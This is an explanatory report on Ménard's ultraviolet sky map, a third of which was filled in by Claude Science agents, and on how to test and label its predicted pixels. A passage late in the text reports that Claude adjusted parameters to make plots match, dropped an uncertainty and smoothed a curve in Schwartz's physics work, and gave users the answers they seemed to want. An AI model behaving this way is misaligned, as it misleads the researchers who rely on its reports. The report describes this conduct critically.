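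The standard test for spatial models is cross-validation. Researchers split the measurements into groups, leave out one group at a time, and predict it from the others. If they choose the groups at random, most of the withheld points have close neighbours in the training data. According to *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023), the results then resemble those of testing a model on its own training data. They overstate how well the model would do in regions that the training data represent poorly. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (2020) describes how such a test made a harvesting machine's soil model look too accurate for soil farther from the machine's current position.

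Ménard's test reduced this problem by hiding whole regions, so a pixel in the middle of one lost the nearest neighbours that a pixel withheld at random would keep. But if the regions were small, even their central pixels were still close to measured sky on all sides.

A deliberately crude method shows how much that can help. It fills each hole with the average brightness around the edge and ignores every other wavelength. In a hidden patch 1 degree wide, the edge might average 900 units and the true value inside might be 1,000, an error of 10 per cent. At the edges of the gap along the Galactic plane, the measurements might average 3,000 units, while the true value in the middle is 6,000. There the same method would be wrong by 50 per cent. (These numbers are invented, but such brightnesses are realistic.)

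Claude's model should do better than this in the plane because it also used infrared, radio and visible data, which cover the whole gap. Using these data has a different risk, because ultraviolet brightness stops rising in proportion to infrared brightness where the dust is thick. In the next invented example, a model has learned from regions of thin dust to predict 300 photon units for every MJy/sr of infrared brightness.

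| Place | Infrared brightness (MJy/sr) | Predicted glow | True glow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patch 1 | 2 | 600 | 660 | −9% |
| Hidden patch 2 | 3 | 900 | 820 | +10% |
| Hidden patch 3 | 4 | 1,200 | 1,080 | +11% |
| Galactic plane | 20 | 6,000 | 4,000 | +50% |

The average absolute error in the hidden patches is 10 per cent, and hiding a thousand more patches with equally thin dust would give the same result. The error in the Galactic plane could also have the opposite sign where the dust lies close to bright stars that GALEX avoided.

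### A more telling test

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for making maps of this kind, recommends testing under conditions that resemble those of the final map. One of its methods calculates the distance from each place that needs a prediction to the nearest measurement, then arranges the test so that the distances from withheld points to the training data have a similar spread.

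For the ultraviolet map, this would mean hiding long strips next to the plane. If GALEX had observed nothing within 10 degrees of the plane, places in this gap would be up to 10 degrees from the nearest measurement. Claude could then hide everything between 10 and 20 degrees from the plane on one side. The gap next to this strip already has no data, so the nearest remaining measurements would lie beyond 20 degrees, and places in the strip would also be up to 10 degrees from them. The strip makes up about 8 per cent of the sky, which would leave plenty of data for training.

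*Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* describes a related test, which removes training data within a chosen distance of the test points and repeats this for different distances to show how the error changes. The width of the gap would be much less of a concern if Claude's error stayed near 10 per cent as the distance grew from 1 degree to 10, but if it rose to 25 per cent, 10 per cent would be too low an estimate for the middle of the plane.

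Distance is only part of the problem, because a strip 15 degrees from the plane has much thinner dust than the plane itself. In a second test, Claude could train a model only on pixels below 8 MJy/sr, the limit of the linear relation in *The diffuse galactic far-ultraviolet sky*, and then use it to predict the dustier measured pixels. A model that simply extended the linear relation would make obvious errors there. Hiding the areas around Orion and Spica would test how well the model handles unusually strong starlight.

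Both tests need only public data. MAST hosts tables of GALEX's diffuse measurements sorted by Galactic latitude, along with a map of infrared emission at 100 micrometres. An agent could quickly use these to pick out either a strip near the Galactic plane or the dustiest pixels.

Even these tests would be easier than the real task, because the dustiest places GALEX measured are probably less dusty than much of what it missed. If the model failed in moderately thick dust, it would almost certainly do badly in the Galactic plane, but success would only make its predictions there more credible.

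### The best case for the test

A test that only uses withheld data far from the training data can also be too harsh. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) repeats and extends a 2021 simulation by Wadoux and colleagues. When the measurements were at random or nearly random places, spatial cross-validation severely overestimated the finished map's error. Most places on such a map have a measurement nearby, so predicting them is easier than predicting the test points, whose nearby measurements have all been removed.

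Some gaps in the ultraviolet sky exist because GALEX skipped a field to avoid one bright star. Measured sky surrounds these gaps, so a hidden patch of the same size imitates them fairly well. The main difference is the bright star itself. For these gaps, 10 per cent may be a reasonable estimate of the error in the glow, and a test with strips 10 degrees wide would overestimate it.

Gaps away from the plane also make up a large share of the missing area. Even if GALEX had missed the entire strip within 10 degrees of the plane, nearly half of the missing third would lie outside it. Some of the area outside the strip is in large gaps rather than isolated holes, but much of it should have thinner dust than the plane.

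The score is also good if it refers to individual pixels. The ratio of ultraviolet to infrared light varies by a factor of ten within a single cloud in Draco, so a straight-line fit to infrared brightness could not come close to 10 per cent there. To reach that level in varied parts of the sky, Claude's model must have gained a lot from the other wavelengths, the surrounding measurements, or both.

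Jo and colleagues found an error of 17.4 per cent for the block they withheld. This is some evidence that such predictions can work in the plane, although their network had learned from other parts of it. If Claude's model also trained on FIMS/SPEAR readings from the plane, an error of about 20 per cent in large-scale far-ultraviolet brightness seems plausible. If it trained on GALEX alone, an error of 50 per cent would not be surprising.

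Schock correctly says that the 10 per cent figure applies to the test areas and not to the sky that GALEX missed. The map's separate uncertainty estimates could allow for larger errors in the Galactic plane, but only if Claude based them on more than this test.

### Checking the predictions in the plane

Astronomers could already roughly check the far-ultraviolet predictions against FIMS/SPEAR data, averaged over pixels a degree wide. In most places they should easily see an error of 50 per cent across a large region, but they would often miss one of 10 per cent, because the two processed versions of the data differ by more than that in some patches.

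The comparison is a fair test only if the agents held those readings out of training. Otherwise, the model would agree with them partly because it was trained on them. Claude could solve this by training a second model without the FIMS/SPEAR data from the plane and comparing its predictions with that data.

For the near ultraviolet, GALEX's late images of the plane would be a stronger check. They would be almost ideal hidden data if the agents did not use them, because they cover the region where the test matters most. Astronomers would first have to calibrate the late scans better, which they could do where the scans cross sky that GALEX had observed earlier.

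A much better check will require NASA's UVEX telescope. According to Caltech's *A Legacy of Deep Synoptic Surveys*, UVEX will be the first to cover the entire Galactic plane in both bands. Its images should go more than 110 times deeper than GALEX's in the far ultraviolet and 50 times deeper in the near ultraviolet. That depth will help astronomers separate faint stars from the glow and check the two predicted layers of Ménard's map individually.

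UVEX also uses a different kind of detector. *NASA's new UVEX space telescope* (Lea, 2026) describes its sensors as based on CMOS technology, which most digital cameras use. A CMOS sensor collects charge in each pixel without the avalanche of electrons that made bright stars dangerous for GALEX. A very bright star can still overload the pixels it falls on, but it should not force the telescope to avoid the whole field.

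The launch has been delayed by about a year. Caltech's *UVEX* page gave 2030 as the expected date, but Faleti (2026), in *NASA's Upcoming UVEX Space Telescope Advances toward New Era of Ultraviolet Astronomy*, reports a target of January 2031. The $590 million mission has passed a key review and can proceed. Gough quotes a white paper that describes a two-year baseline mission, so UVEX would probably finish its survey in 2033 at the earliest. Caltech promises to release calibrated data with no period of exclusive access, so comparisons in parts of the plane could start sooner.

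For a clean test, astronomers should use the version of the map Ménard published in October 2026, because nobody could have adjusted it to fit UVEX data. They would first have to put the map and the UVEX images on the same brightness scale and remove any foreground light from the images. If the map were then too bright or too faint by the same amount everywhere, the cause would probably be GALEX's uncertain zero level. An error that grew with the thickness of the dust would suggest a problem with the relation Claude's model learned.

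## How measured and predicted pixels are kept apart

Prediction errors in the Galactic plane may be much larger than the 10 per cent found in the hidden regions, so anyone who wants numbers from the map needs to know which pixels are predicted. Ménard provides the "measured" and "predicted" labels and the uncertainty estimates on a separate page at Johns Hopkins. A researcher who wants only telescope data can drop the predicted pixels and keep about two-thirds of the sky.

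Labeling each pixel "measured" or "predicted" may not be enough. GALEX's far-ultraviolet detector failed four years before the mission ended, so some parts of the sky have a near-ultraviolet measurement but need a far-ultraviolet prediction. A "measured" pixel could also come from GALEX, Swift or FIMS/SPEAR, which differ greatly in sharpness. A separate label for each band and instrument would cover both cases. News reports about the map don't mention whether the labels are that detailed, what file format they use, or whether Ménard has released the code.

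Anthropic says that every Claude Science output comes with an auditable history of how it was made, so a record of the processing should exist. Other researchers would need the part that lists the model's inputs, because if they compare a prediction with data that went into it, they may only rediscover the model's assumptions.

### How a circular result arises

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts 300 photon units of ultraviolet glow for every MJy/sr of infrared brightness. In one dusty part of the plane the true ratio is only 150, perhaps because the grains there scatter less light. A researcher who plots the map's predicted ultraviolet values there against an infrared map will find a neat line with a slope of 300. Because that slope came from the model, the researcher could wrongly conclude that the dust there is ordinary.

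The problem is harder to notice in the real model because it has several inputs. Radio and visible data would move its predictions off the line, so the plot would have some scatter and look like a plot of real measurements. Using a different infrared map would not help much, since both maps show the same warm dust.

Mixing the two kinds of pixel can also bias a fit. If half the pixels in the example are measurements and half are predictions, with the same range of infrared brightness, the fitted slope will be 225, halfway between the true slope and the one built into the model. The result will also look more precise than it is. Doubling the number of pixels normally reduces the statistical uncertainty by about 30 per cent, but the predicted half contains no new ultraviolet observations.

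*Far-Ultraviolet diffuse emission as a tracer of Galactic extinction* makes this kind of comparison, between the ultraviolet glow GALEX measured near the north Galactic pole and a map of how much dust reddens starlight. The team behind Planck, a European satellite, derived the reddening from infrared emission. For individual pixels near the pole, the uncertainty is a large fraction of the reddening. A measured ultraviolet value can help reveal an error in the reddening map because it comes from a different telescope and a different physical process. An ultraviolet value predicted from infrared data could contain the same error, and the two maps would then match even though both were wrong.

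*Modeling the Cosmic Ultraviolet Background at the North Galactic Pole* (2025) uses similar data to study the dust grains. It calculates how bright the glow should be for different values of the fraction of light that grains scatter and how strongly they scatter it forwards, then looks for the combinations that match GALEX's measurements. With predicted pixels, the same method would mostly return the average properties of dust in the regions where the model was trained. If grains in the Galactic plane were different, the fit could easily fail to show it.

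### What predicted pixels are good for

Teaching is the easiest use of the predicted pixels to justify, as long as the students know which parts of the map are estimates. The predictions also make a reasonable background for a chart of other objects, where black gaps would be distracting.

Predicted pixels can also help astronomers plan observations. For a faint source against a bright sky, the exposure time needed is roughly proportional to the sky's brightness. If the map predicts 4,000 units and the true value is 6,000, the exposure should be 50 per cent longer than planned, which a sensible margin can cover. But if bright light could damage the detector, planners should check the brightest stars against real measurements, such as those from TD-1.

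Predicted pixels are poorly suited to searching for new objects because they would probably leave out unusual sources, such as hidden white dwarfs. A small bright patch in a predicted area isn't a detection, though it could be a good reason to point a telescope there.

Counting ultraviolet stars is unreliable for a different reason. The stars in the predicted layer are real, but the number above any brightness limit depends on the conversion from visible to ultraviolet brightness. If stars were spread evenly through space with no dust between them, the number brighter than a limit *F* would be proportional to *F*^(−1.5). If the predictions then made every star half as bright as it really is, the count would fall to 0.5^1.5, or about 35 per cent, of the true number.

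### What the uncertainty estimates would have to do

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as it implies. If pixels have values of 1,000 ± 200 photon units and the errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should lie between 800 and 1,200 for about 68 per cent of them and between 600 and 1,400 for about 95 per cent.

The stated range should contain the true value in 68 per cent of test pixels, both overall and in each kind of sky. Suppose 80 per cent of the test pixels have thin dust and 20 per cent have thick dust, and the range contains the true value in 75 per cent of the thin-dust pixels but only 40 per cent of the thick-dust ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40 = 68 per cent, which matches the target even though the uncertainties are much too small in thick dust.

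Repasky, Mazarico and colleagues (2026) tested this on maps of the Moon's surface in *Improving Lunar Topography with Deep Learning Schrödinger Bridges*. In test patches, the predicted uncertainty was typically within a factor of about 2 of the actual average error. Estimates this close are useful, but if the errors in the ultraviolet map were spread twice as widely as stated, only 38 per cent of true values would fall inside the 68 per cent range.

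Nobody can do this test for the real gaps yet. The uncertainty should at least grow where the dust is thicker than anything in the training data. Users can check this by comparing the uncertainty layer in the plane and at high latitudes. If the uncertainty is about 10 per cent in both places, it is probably too low in the plane.

One number per pixel also cannot show whether the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, in which case they mostly cancel in an average, or come from the same mistake. An astronomer adding up the light of a whole cloud needs to know which is closer to the truth.

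One solution is to publish several versions of the predicted sky, each a plausible random draw from the model. The astronomer can add up the cloud's light in each version and see how much the total varies. *Forward modeling linear variable filter data* (Saydjari, Hainje and colleagues, 2026) does this on a small scale, providing the average prediction and two random draws for infrared maps made from NASA's SPHEREx survey. Two draws give only a rough idea of the spread, but they show whether errors tend to affect whole regions.

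### How cosmologists handle filled-in maps

Cosmologists have a lot of experience with this problem from studying the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. It reaches Earth from every direction, but the Milky Way outshines it near the Galactic plane, and distant galaxies contaminate smaller spots elsewhere. Cosmologists often cut out the affected areas and fill the holes with estimates.

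*Planck 2018 results. IV. Diffuse component separation* (2018) describes how the Planck team recorded which pixels it had filled in. For one of its methods, SEVEM, the team released masks showing where it had filled in data at each frequency, plus a joint mask for the frequencies used in the final map. A confidence mask marks the sky that the team considers suitable for analysis.

The masks differ because filled pixels are not always bad. The team left some inside the area it recommends, as a compromise between removing contamination and keeping the mask well behaved. In the intensity map, these pixels cover about 0.4 per cent of the sky (about 165 square degrees). Ménard's predicted pixels cover about 80 times that area.

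Like masks of filled pixels, Ménard's labels record where each value came from, not how accurate it is. A "measured" pixel on a very bright star may be badly wrong because GALEX undercounted the light, while a "predicted" pixel may be fairly accurate if it fills a small gap far from the Galactic plane. Users have to judge from the uncertainty layer whether a value is good enough for their purpose.

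Planck's masks are also incomplete. They omit some pixels that the team filled in while building the templates (the maps of unwanted foreground light that it subtracted from the data), because it did not fill those pixels directly in the cleaned maps. Estimated values can therefore affect pixels that no mask marks. Something similar could happen in the ultraviolet map if the agents filled in the areas around bright stars before combining the surveys.

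Filled values can also affect measured pixels during later analysis. *Hemispherical Power Asymmetry in intensity and polarization for Planck PR4 data* (2023) examines this for a pattern in the radiation's polarisation called the E-mode. Calculating the E-mode at one point requires data from the sky around it, so a poor estimate inside a hole causes errors outside it. To measure these errors, the researchers calculated the E-mode from complete simulated skies, then filled in part of the same skies and calculated it again. For their main results, they dropped the pixels where the relative error exceeded 40 per cent, which removed only a moderate amount of sky.

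Blurring the ultraviolet map would cause the same trouble. A measured pixel right beside a large, straight-edged gap would get about half of its new value from predictions but would still be labeled "measured". An astronomer who blurs the map should therefore also exclude a border of measured pixels at least as wide as the blur.

Researchers sometimes need filled pixels only for an intermediate step. *Non-Gaussianity in Cosmology* (2021) describes a search for subtle statistical patterns that begins by filtering the map to separate structures of different sizes. A hole with sharp edges would disturb the filtered map far beyond the hole. So the researchers first give each missing pixel the average value of its neighbours, and repeat this 2,000 times to get a smooth fill. After filtering, they mask the same areas again and calculate the result from the remaining pixels. The predicted ultraviolet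 pixels would suit this kind of work because they would only have to prevent sharp edges.

*LiteBIRD Science Goals and Forecasts. E-mode Anomalies* (2025), a study for a planned microwave satellite, warns that "inpainting is not a remedy for contaminated data". Its method fills holes with random values that fit both an assumed model of the sky and the surrounding pixels. It is very sensitive to any mismatch between the model and those pixels, so the team made a mask to exclude pixels with leftover foreground light. The mask left 93.9 per cent of the sky usable, and the ultraviolet model had to fill more than five times as much sky as that mask removed.

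Ménard's map is also meant to show what is really there, so a realistic texture is not enough. *Using the 2-MASS Photometric Redshift Survey to optimize LIGO Follow-Up Observations* (2016) points out that cosmologists usually need only a fill with the right statistical properties, even if individual spots are in the wrong place. In that study, however, the positions mattered too, because it estimated where galaxies lie behind the Milky Way to help astronomers decide where to point telescopes after detecting a gravitational wave.

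The 2016 study tested which filled-in structures were reliable by resampling its galaxy catalogue many times and making a new filled map from each sample. Most of the dense clumps kept appearing, which shows that they did not depend on a few particular galaxies. However, every map was made with the same method, so any errors in the method would affect all of them.

### Missing data in maps of interstellar clouds

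Maps of dust and gas resemble the ultraviolet map more closely. *A Deep, High-Angular Resolution 3D Dust Map of the Southern Galactic Plane* (2025) measures dust by how much it dims and reddens the stars behind it. Where the map has no usable stars, the team estimates the dust from neighbouring pixels and marks the estimate in a bitmask, a set of yes-or-no flags stored for each pixel.

Large holes take seven rounds to fill. The first estimates use real data, but later ones also use earlier estimates, so the order of filling can change the result. The team always works outwards from the same point near the centre of the survey so that anyone repeating the process gets the same map. A plain "infilled" flag does not show how far a pixel is from real data, but users of Ménard's map could use the labels alone to calculate the distance from each predicted pixel to the nearest measured one.

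The team also warns that its filled values are too low. Thick dust hides stars, so the pixels without stars tend to be dustier than their neighbours. GALEX's gaps have a similar bias because the telescope avoided bright areas. The map's uncertainty estimates won't include the resulting error unless someone adds it.

Saydjari and colleagues filled much smaller holes. They were mapping infrared light from carbon-rich molecules between the stars, so they masked the stars and estimated the glow behind them. They used a Gaussian process, which learns how similar pixels usually are at different separations. It can allow for more similarity in one direction than another, which helps it continue a filament across a hole. A mask column in the finished data flags each filled pixel, and the uncertainty for those pixels describes the prediction rather than the instrument's noise.

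Storing each pixel's flag with its brightness makes the flag harder to lose. If the flags are in a separate file, someone could easily download the map without them and pass it on.

### What happened when the picture circulated

The main news reports all mentioned the predicted third, but they gave it different prominence.

| Source | Headline | Where the prediction appears | Main picture |
|---|---|---|---|
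| Ménard | "First complete map", no mention of prediction | Caption directly below the map | The map |
| 赛博禅心 | First complete map, no mention of prediction | Second paragraph, in bold | The map, captioned only "all-sky ultraviolet map" |
| IT之家 | First all-sky map, with AI helping to draw about a third | First sentence, in bold | No caption |
| Schock | Claude Science maps what the eye never sees | Summary at the top | An AI-generated illustration, labelled as such |

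IT之家 was the only outlet to put the one-third figure in its headline, but the wording is ambiguous. The agents processed the whole map, yet readers could think that AI drew a third of it and people drew the rest. The article itself explains clearly that not every pixel is a measurement, and it mentions the labels and uncertainties.

Within three hours on October 10, at least three Chinese sites had copies of the article, which kept most of this information. Sina's copy has the same headline and opening statement that a model estimated about a third of the map. The DoNews copy also kept the explanation of the labels but dropped the only picture caption, which credited the sources of the visible, infrared and radio images.

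When people share a link, social networks usually build a preview from a title, short description and picture supplied by the page. For Ménard's post on Anthropic's site, the title and description both refer to the first complete map and neither mentions prediction, but the description of Schock's article begins with the fact that a third of the map is calculated. Schock also found no independent check of the "first complete" claim.

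A copied picture has no label layer, because an ordinary image file stores each pixel's colour but not where the underlying value came from. Shrinking the picture can also mix measured and predicted sky in a single pixel at the edge of a gap. The map in Ménard's post is 2,400 pixels wide and the lead picture in IT之家's report is 640, so each pixel in a version that small would cover about 14 of the original ones.

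The distinction between measured and predicted pixels matters more for Ménard's map than for most scientific data, because people will mainly use the map as a picture. The bright band of the Milky Way draws the eye, and much of it is predicted. A thin outline drawn into the image around the predicted areas would remain in copies and hide very little. A lecturer could also show the map with its gaps next to the finished one. 赛博禅心 includes a similar picture, showing four steps from a map full of gaps to a complete one.

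## What Ménard did and what the agents did

In his acknowledgements, Ménard thanks everyone who worked on the space missions and released the data, and then the agents that did the patient work. According to 赛博禅心, he says that he only guided them. This is partly accurate, since the task could be stated in about a sentence and he worked on other projects while the agents computed. But guiding them included several decisions that depended on his knowledge of astronomy.

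### How Claude Science works

Anthropic released Claude Science in beta on June 30, 2026, and Ménard began the map that summer. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) explains that a user types a request in plain language to a general coordinating agent. This agent can start other agents and pass work to specialists, including ones the user has created. It has more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors, which give it instructions for particular tasks and access to outside databases and programs.

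The agents write code and run it on a laptop, a laboratory's own computing cluster or rented processors. Before a large job, Claude drafts a plan and asks permission to use any new computing resource. It can then run the job on anywhere from one to several hundred graphics processors. The session keeps data in memory, so the agents need to load a large dataset only once, which helps when they have to process tens of thousands of GALEX images repeatedly.

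Claude Science saves every figure with the code that produced it, the software environment, a plain-language description and the full message history. For the ultraviolet map, that history would show which decisions came from Ménard and which from the agents, but the news reports give only a summary.

A separate reviewer agent inspects the results as the work proceeds. Anthropic says this agent flags incorrect citations, numbers that it cannot trace to a source, and figures that do not match their code. The faint circles in Ménard's map were none of these faults, because they would still be there even if every pixel were traceable and the picture matched its code exactly. 赛博禅心 does not say whether the two rounds of review used this standard reviewer or agents with other instructions. If they used the standard reviewer, the fact that it checks for other faults would explain why the map passed.

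### Finding the data

Anthropic set up Claude Science mainly for biology and chemistry, with connections to databases of genes, proteins and chemical compounds. It has no such connections for astronomy, so the agents searched the web for public ultraviolet surveys.

Agents can be unreliable at this kind of work. Luebbert, whose team builds tools for tracking viral outbreaks, gave several AI systems 120 requests for virus sequences from a public database. The systems' average accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 per cent. One request should have returned 266 Ebola sequences, but an older Claude model, Sonnet 4, found 106 on its first attempt, 15 on its second and 5 on its third. When the team gave the systems a dedicated retrieval program, all of them scored above 90 per cent, and the best reached 99.7.

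GALEX's archive may be easier to use than the virus database, where much of the filtering is hidden behind a web page. A missing image would also leave a visible hole in the map, unlike a missing virus sequence, but Claude's model would then have filled the hole. If the agents had failed to retrieve 1 per cent of the 38,000 observations, up to about 430 square degrees of observed sky would have been labelled "predicted". The label would be correct, but users would probably assume that GALEX had never observed that area. They could check by comparing the predicted pixels with the archive's list of observations.

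### The work cycle

According to 赛博禅心, Ménard exchanged a few messages with Claude to settle the next step, then went back to his other projects while Claude computed for several hours. They repeated this over several days and produced more than ten major versions. The table shows who did what, as far as the published accounts make it clear.

| Part of the work | Ménard | The agents |
|---|---|---|
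| Goal | Asked for one complete map on a common scale | |
| Data | | Searched for public surveys and downloaded them |
| Code | | Wrote and ran it |
| Method | Asked for inpainting and discussed each step | Carried out the steps, and probably chose most of the details |
| Accuracy test | Had Claude hide known regions | Predicted the hidden values |
| Faults | Noticed the circles | Listed airglow as a known problem, and later traced the circles to it and removed them |
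| Judging the result | Examined the images and asked for changes | Reviewed the map twice |

The choice of methods is the hardest part to credit to either Ménard or the agents. Inpainting can be done in many ways, and someone had to choose the type of model, its inputs, the size of the mask around each bright star and the order of priority among surveys. These details can change the map considerably. Ménard may have settled some of them in his conversations with Claude, or he may have accepted what the agents proposed. The reports credit him with the idea of hiding known regions, but that could also have come up in such a conversation.

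### Days instead of weeks

According to the official account, which 赛博禅心 repeats, the work took days with Claude and would have taken a person weeks. The figure of weeks is an estimate, since nobody made the map by hand for comparison, but it is believable for someone who knows the archives well. Murthy found it painful just to reconstruct the time of night for GALEX's observations, which was only one part of correcting for airglow.

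The comparison doesn't include the hours Ménard himself worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project took 12 cycles over five days, each with half an hour of discussion and four hours of computing. Ménard would have spent 6 hours on the map. If the alternative was three 40-hour weeks of his own work, the project would have taken about a quarter of the calendar time but only a twentieth of his working hours. Because astronomers kept putting the task off when they were busy, the reduction in working hours matters more.

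Some of the hours went to steps that take an agent as long as a person, such as downloading an archive or running the same program on the same processors. With agents, though, nobody has to sit and wait for these steps to finish, or come back at midnight to start the next one.

Other users' time savings are also their own estimates, but some rest on better comparisons. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that with Claude Science, his group's genetic analyses took about a tenth of the time they used to. His group had done such work before the software existed, so he could compare the two from experience. The group also validated the results independently. A fair time estimate for the ultraviolet map would have to include such independent validation, but the reports describe no checks beyond the hidden-region test, the agents'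 reviews and Ménard's own inspection.

### What guiding the agents involved

Ménard had already made decisions about the map in his short instruction. He asked for all the surveys on one scale, which a newcomer might not have known to request. He also asked the agents to fill every gap. Another astronomer might have preferred a map that showed only the measured sky and left the gaps empty, which would have been more useful for research but less useful in a lecture.

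Later, he had to decide when the map was good enough for teaching. He also had to look for faults in each version, and his earlier work with GALEX data probably helped with that.

Ménard was also an expert in the models. According to *Brice Ménard*, the Santa Fe Institute's profile of him as an external professor, he worked mainly on astrophysics and now studies the physics of learning and the properties of neural networks. At Johns Hopkins he is a professor of physics and astronomy with secondary appointments in cognitive science and computer science. His results show what Claude Science can do when used by an expert in both the data and the models, which few astronomers are. Someone who knew only one of them might have needed longer or accepted a worse map.

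### A test on the first day

A researcher at the University of Virginia with no reported connection to Anthropic tried Claude Science on the day of its release. *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026) describes the project, which the researcher, like Ménard, had put off for well over a year. A reviewer of an earlier paper had asked for evidence that endangered species sometimes move to less threatened categories on the international Red List. The researcher had no time to do the analysis and deleted the sentence that made this claim.

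Claude Science presented a plan for approval and then worked for about two hours without help. It spent most of that time waiting, because its code paused between requests to avoid overloading the Red List's server. It compared the earliest and latest assessments of 36,492 species or other groups. Among sharks and rays, 30.5 per cent had moved to a more threatened category and 8.1 per cent to a less threatened one. This request and a literature review together used up the researcher's five-hour allowance and cost about $50 more.

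In the analysis, Claude warned that the apparent improvement among mammals and amphibians was almost certainly not a real recovery, since species also change category when experts reclassify them or learn more about them. But when the researcher looked quickly through the code, they found choices they would probably not have made, and they decided to check everything meticulously before publishing a paper. Claude had similarly listed known problems with the ultraviolet map early in that project. Both the warning and the list were correct, but in each project a person still found something the agents had not dealt with.

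### A physics calculation that needed constant checking

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, supervised Claude much more closely. In *vibe physics*, he recounts spending the last two weeks of December 2025 guiding an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a calculation about particle collisions. When an electron hits its antiparticle, debris sprays out, and a number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape. The standard approximation fails near one value of this number, and Schwartz wanted to correct it there. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check every step.

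Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and did not edit any files. Claude worked from a plan with 102 tasks and had a 20-page draft by the end of the third day. The draft looked professional, but when Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. In one plot, Claude had left out a source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

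The worst error was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first either, and needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then told Claude what was wrong in two sentences, and Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results. Ménard's circles were a similar fault, which the agents could repair once an expert had pointed it out.

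Schwartz also had models from OpenAI and Google check Claude's calculations. They caught some of its errors, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms. This makes it more plausible that the two rounds of review of Ménard's map could both have missed the same kind of error.

Schwartz's paper came out on January 5, 2026, after more than 110 drafts, and other physicists are using it. He estimates that the work, which took two weeks, would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a graduate student. That makes it about 6 to 11 times faster than working alone and 26 to 52 times faster than working with a student, so the tenfold gain he reports fits the first comparison. The first draft took only about a fifth of the two weeks, but it was wrong, so measuring the time to that draft would have greatly overstated the gain.

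Schwartz and the Virginia researcher both concluded that an expert has to check the work, but Schwartz had gone through every step before writing, while the Virginia researcher had only glanced at the code. Ménard is somewhere between them, since he worked through more than ten versions and tested the predictions, but there is no mention in the reports of a line-by-line check of the code.

Schwartz found that under pressure Claude would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, which suggests checking two things in the map. The first is whether the agents, told to remove visible discs, subtracted the airglow properly or just blended the edges until the discs disappeared. The report that they corrected all 38,000 observations suggests they subtracted it. If so, the corrections should vary with the time of night and the angle from the Sun, as airglow does. The second thing to check is the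 uncertainty layer, because the uncertainties in Schwartz's faulty plot looked just as he had hoped. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the map's published record would have to show how Claude calculated the uncertainties before anyone could rely on them.

### The interests involved

Anthropic sells access to Claude Science, employs Ménard and published his account of the map. The introduction to Ménard's post discloses the connection but does not say whether he made the map as part of his job there.

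Schwartz's account also appeared on Anthropic's site, as one of the first articles on its science blog. In its introduction to the blog, Anthropic calls faster scientific progress a core part of its mission but acknowledges that models can invent results, flatter users and get stuck on problems a specialist would find trivial. Both accounts include embarrassing mistakes by Claude, which makes them more credible than ordinary advertising.

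The larger problem is that a company has little reason to publish articles about projects that fail. Schwartz says that he now uses AI for all his research and that most of his attempts at ambitious problems fail. The ultraviolet map is good evidence that Claude Science can produce such a result, but we can't infer from it how often similar projects succeed.

### Astronomers outside the project

Neither 赛博禅心 nor Schock quotes an astronomer from outside the project. Astronomers were already arguing about AI agents before the map appeared. In *Agentic research is oxymoronic*, a comment in *Nature Astronomy*, Hogg (2026) argues that agents remove the need for people to interpret scientific results, and that this will make researchers distrust the literature.

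The first objection can apply even to a map that astronomers interpret for themselves, because making the map required interpretation, such as deciding how much of a faint glow came from the Earth's atmosphere and how much from the Galaxy. Ménard did some of this interpretation when he recognised the circles, and the agents did much of the rest. Hogg's concern about distrust is harder to answer while other astronomers have only a summary of the method. Releasing the code and message history would let them see how the agents made these judgements.

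AI reviewers can also report faults that do not exist. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines a widely shared project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published astrophysics papers. The project checked 659 papers in detail and listed 872 "major errors". Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few from papers that Torrey knew. The first on the list concerned a claim that galaxy simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was generous but supported by evidence, so he did not consider it an error.

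Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own, and that experts have had to spend time correcting them. Torrey's examples are too few to show how many of the 872 are false, but they suggest a drawback to making AI reviewers stricter. Stricter reviewers might have found the circles in Ménard's map, but would probably also have given him more false alarms to check.
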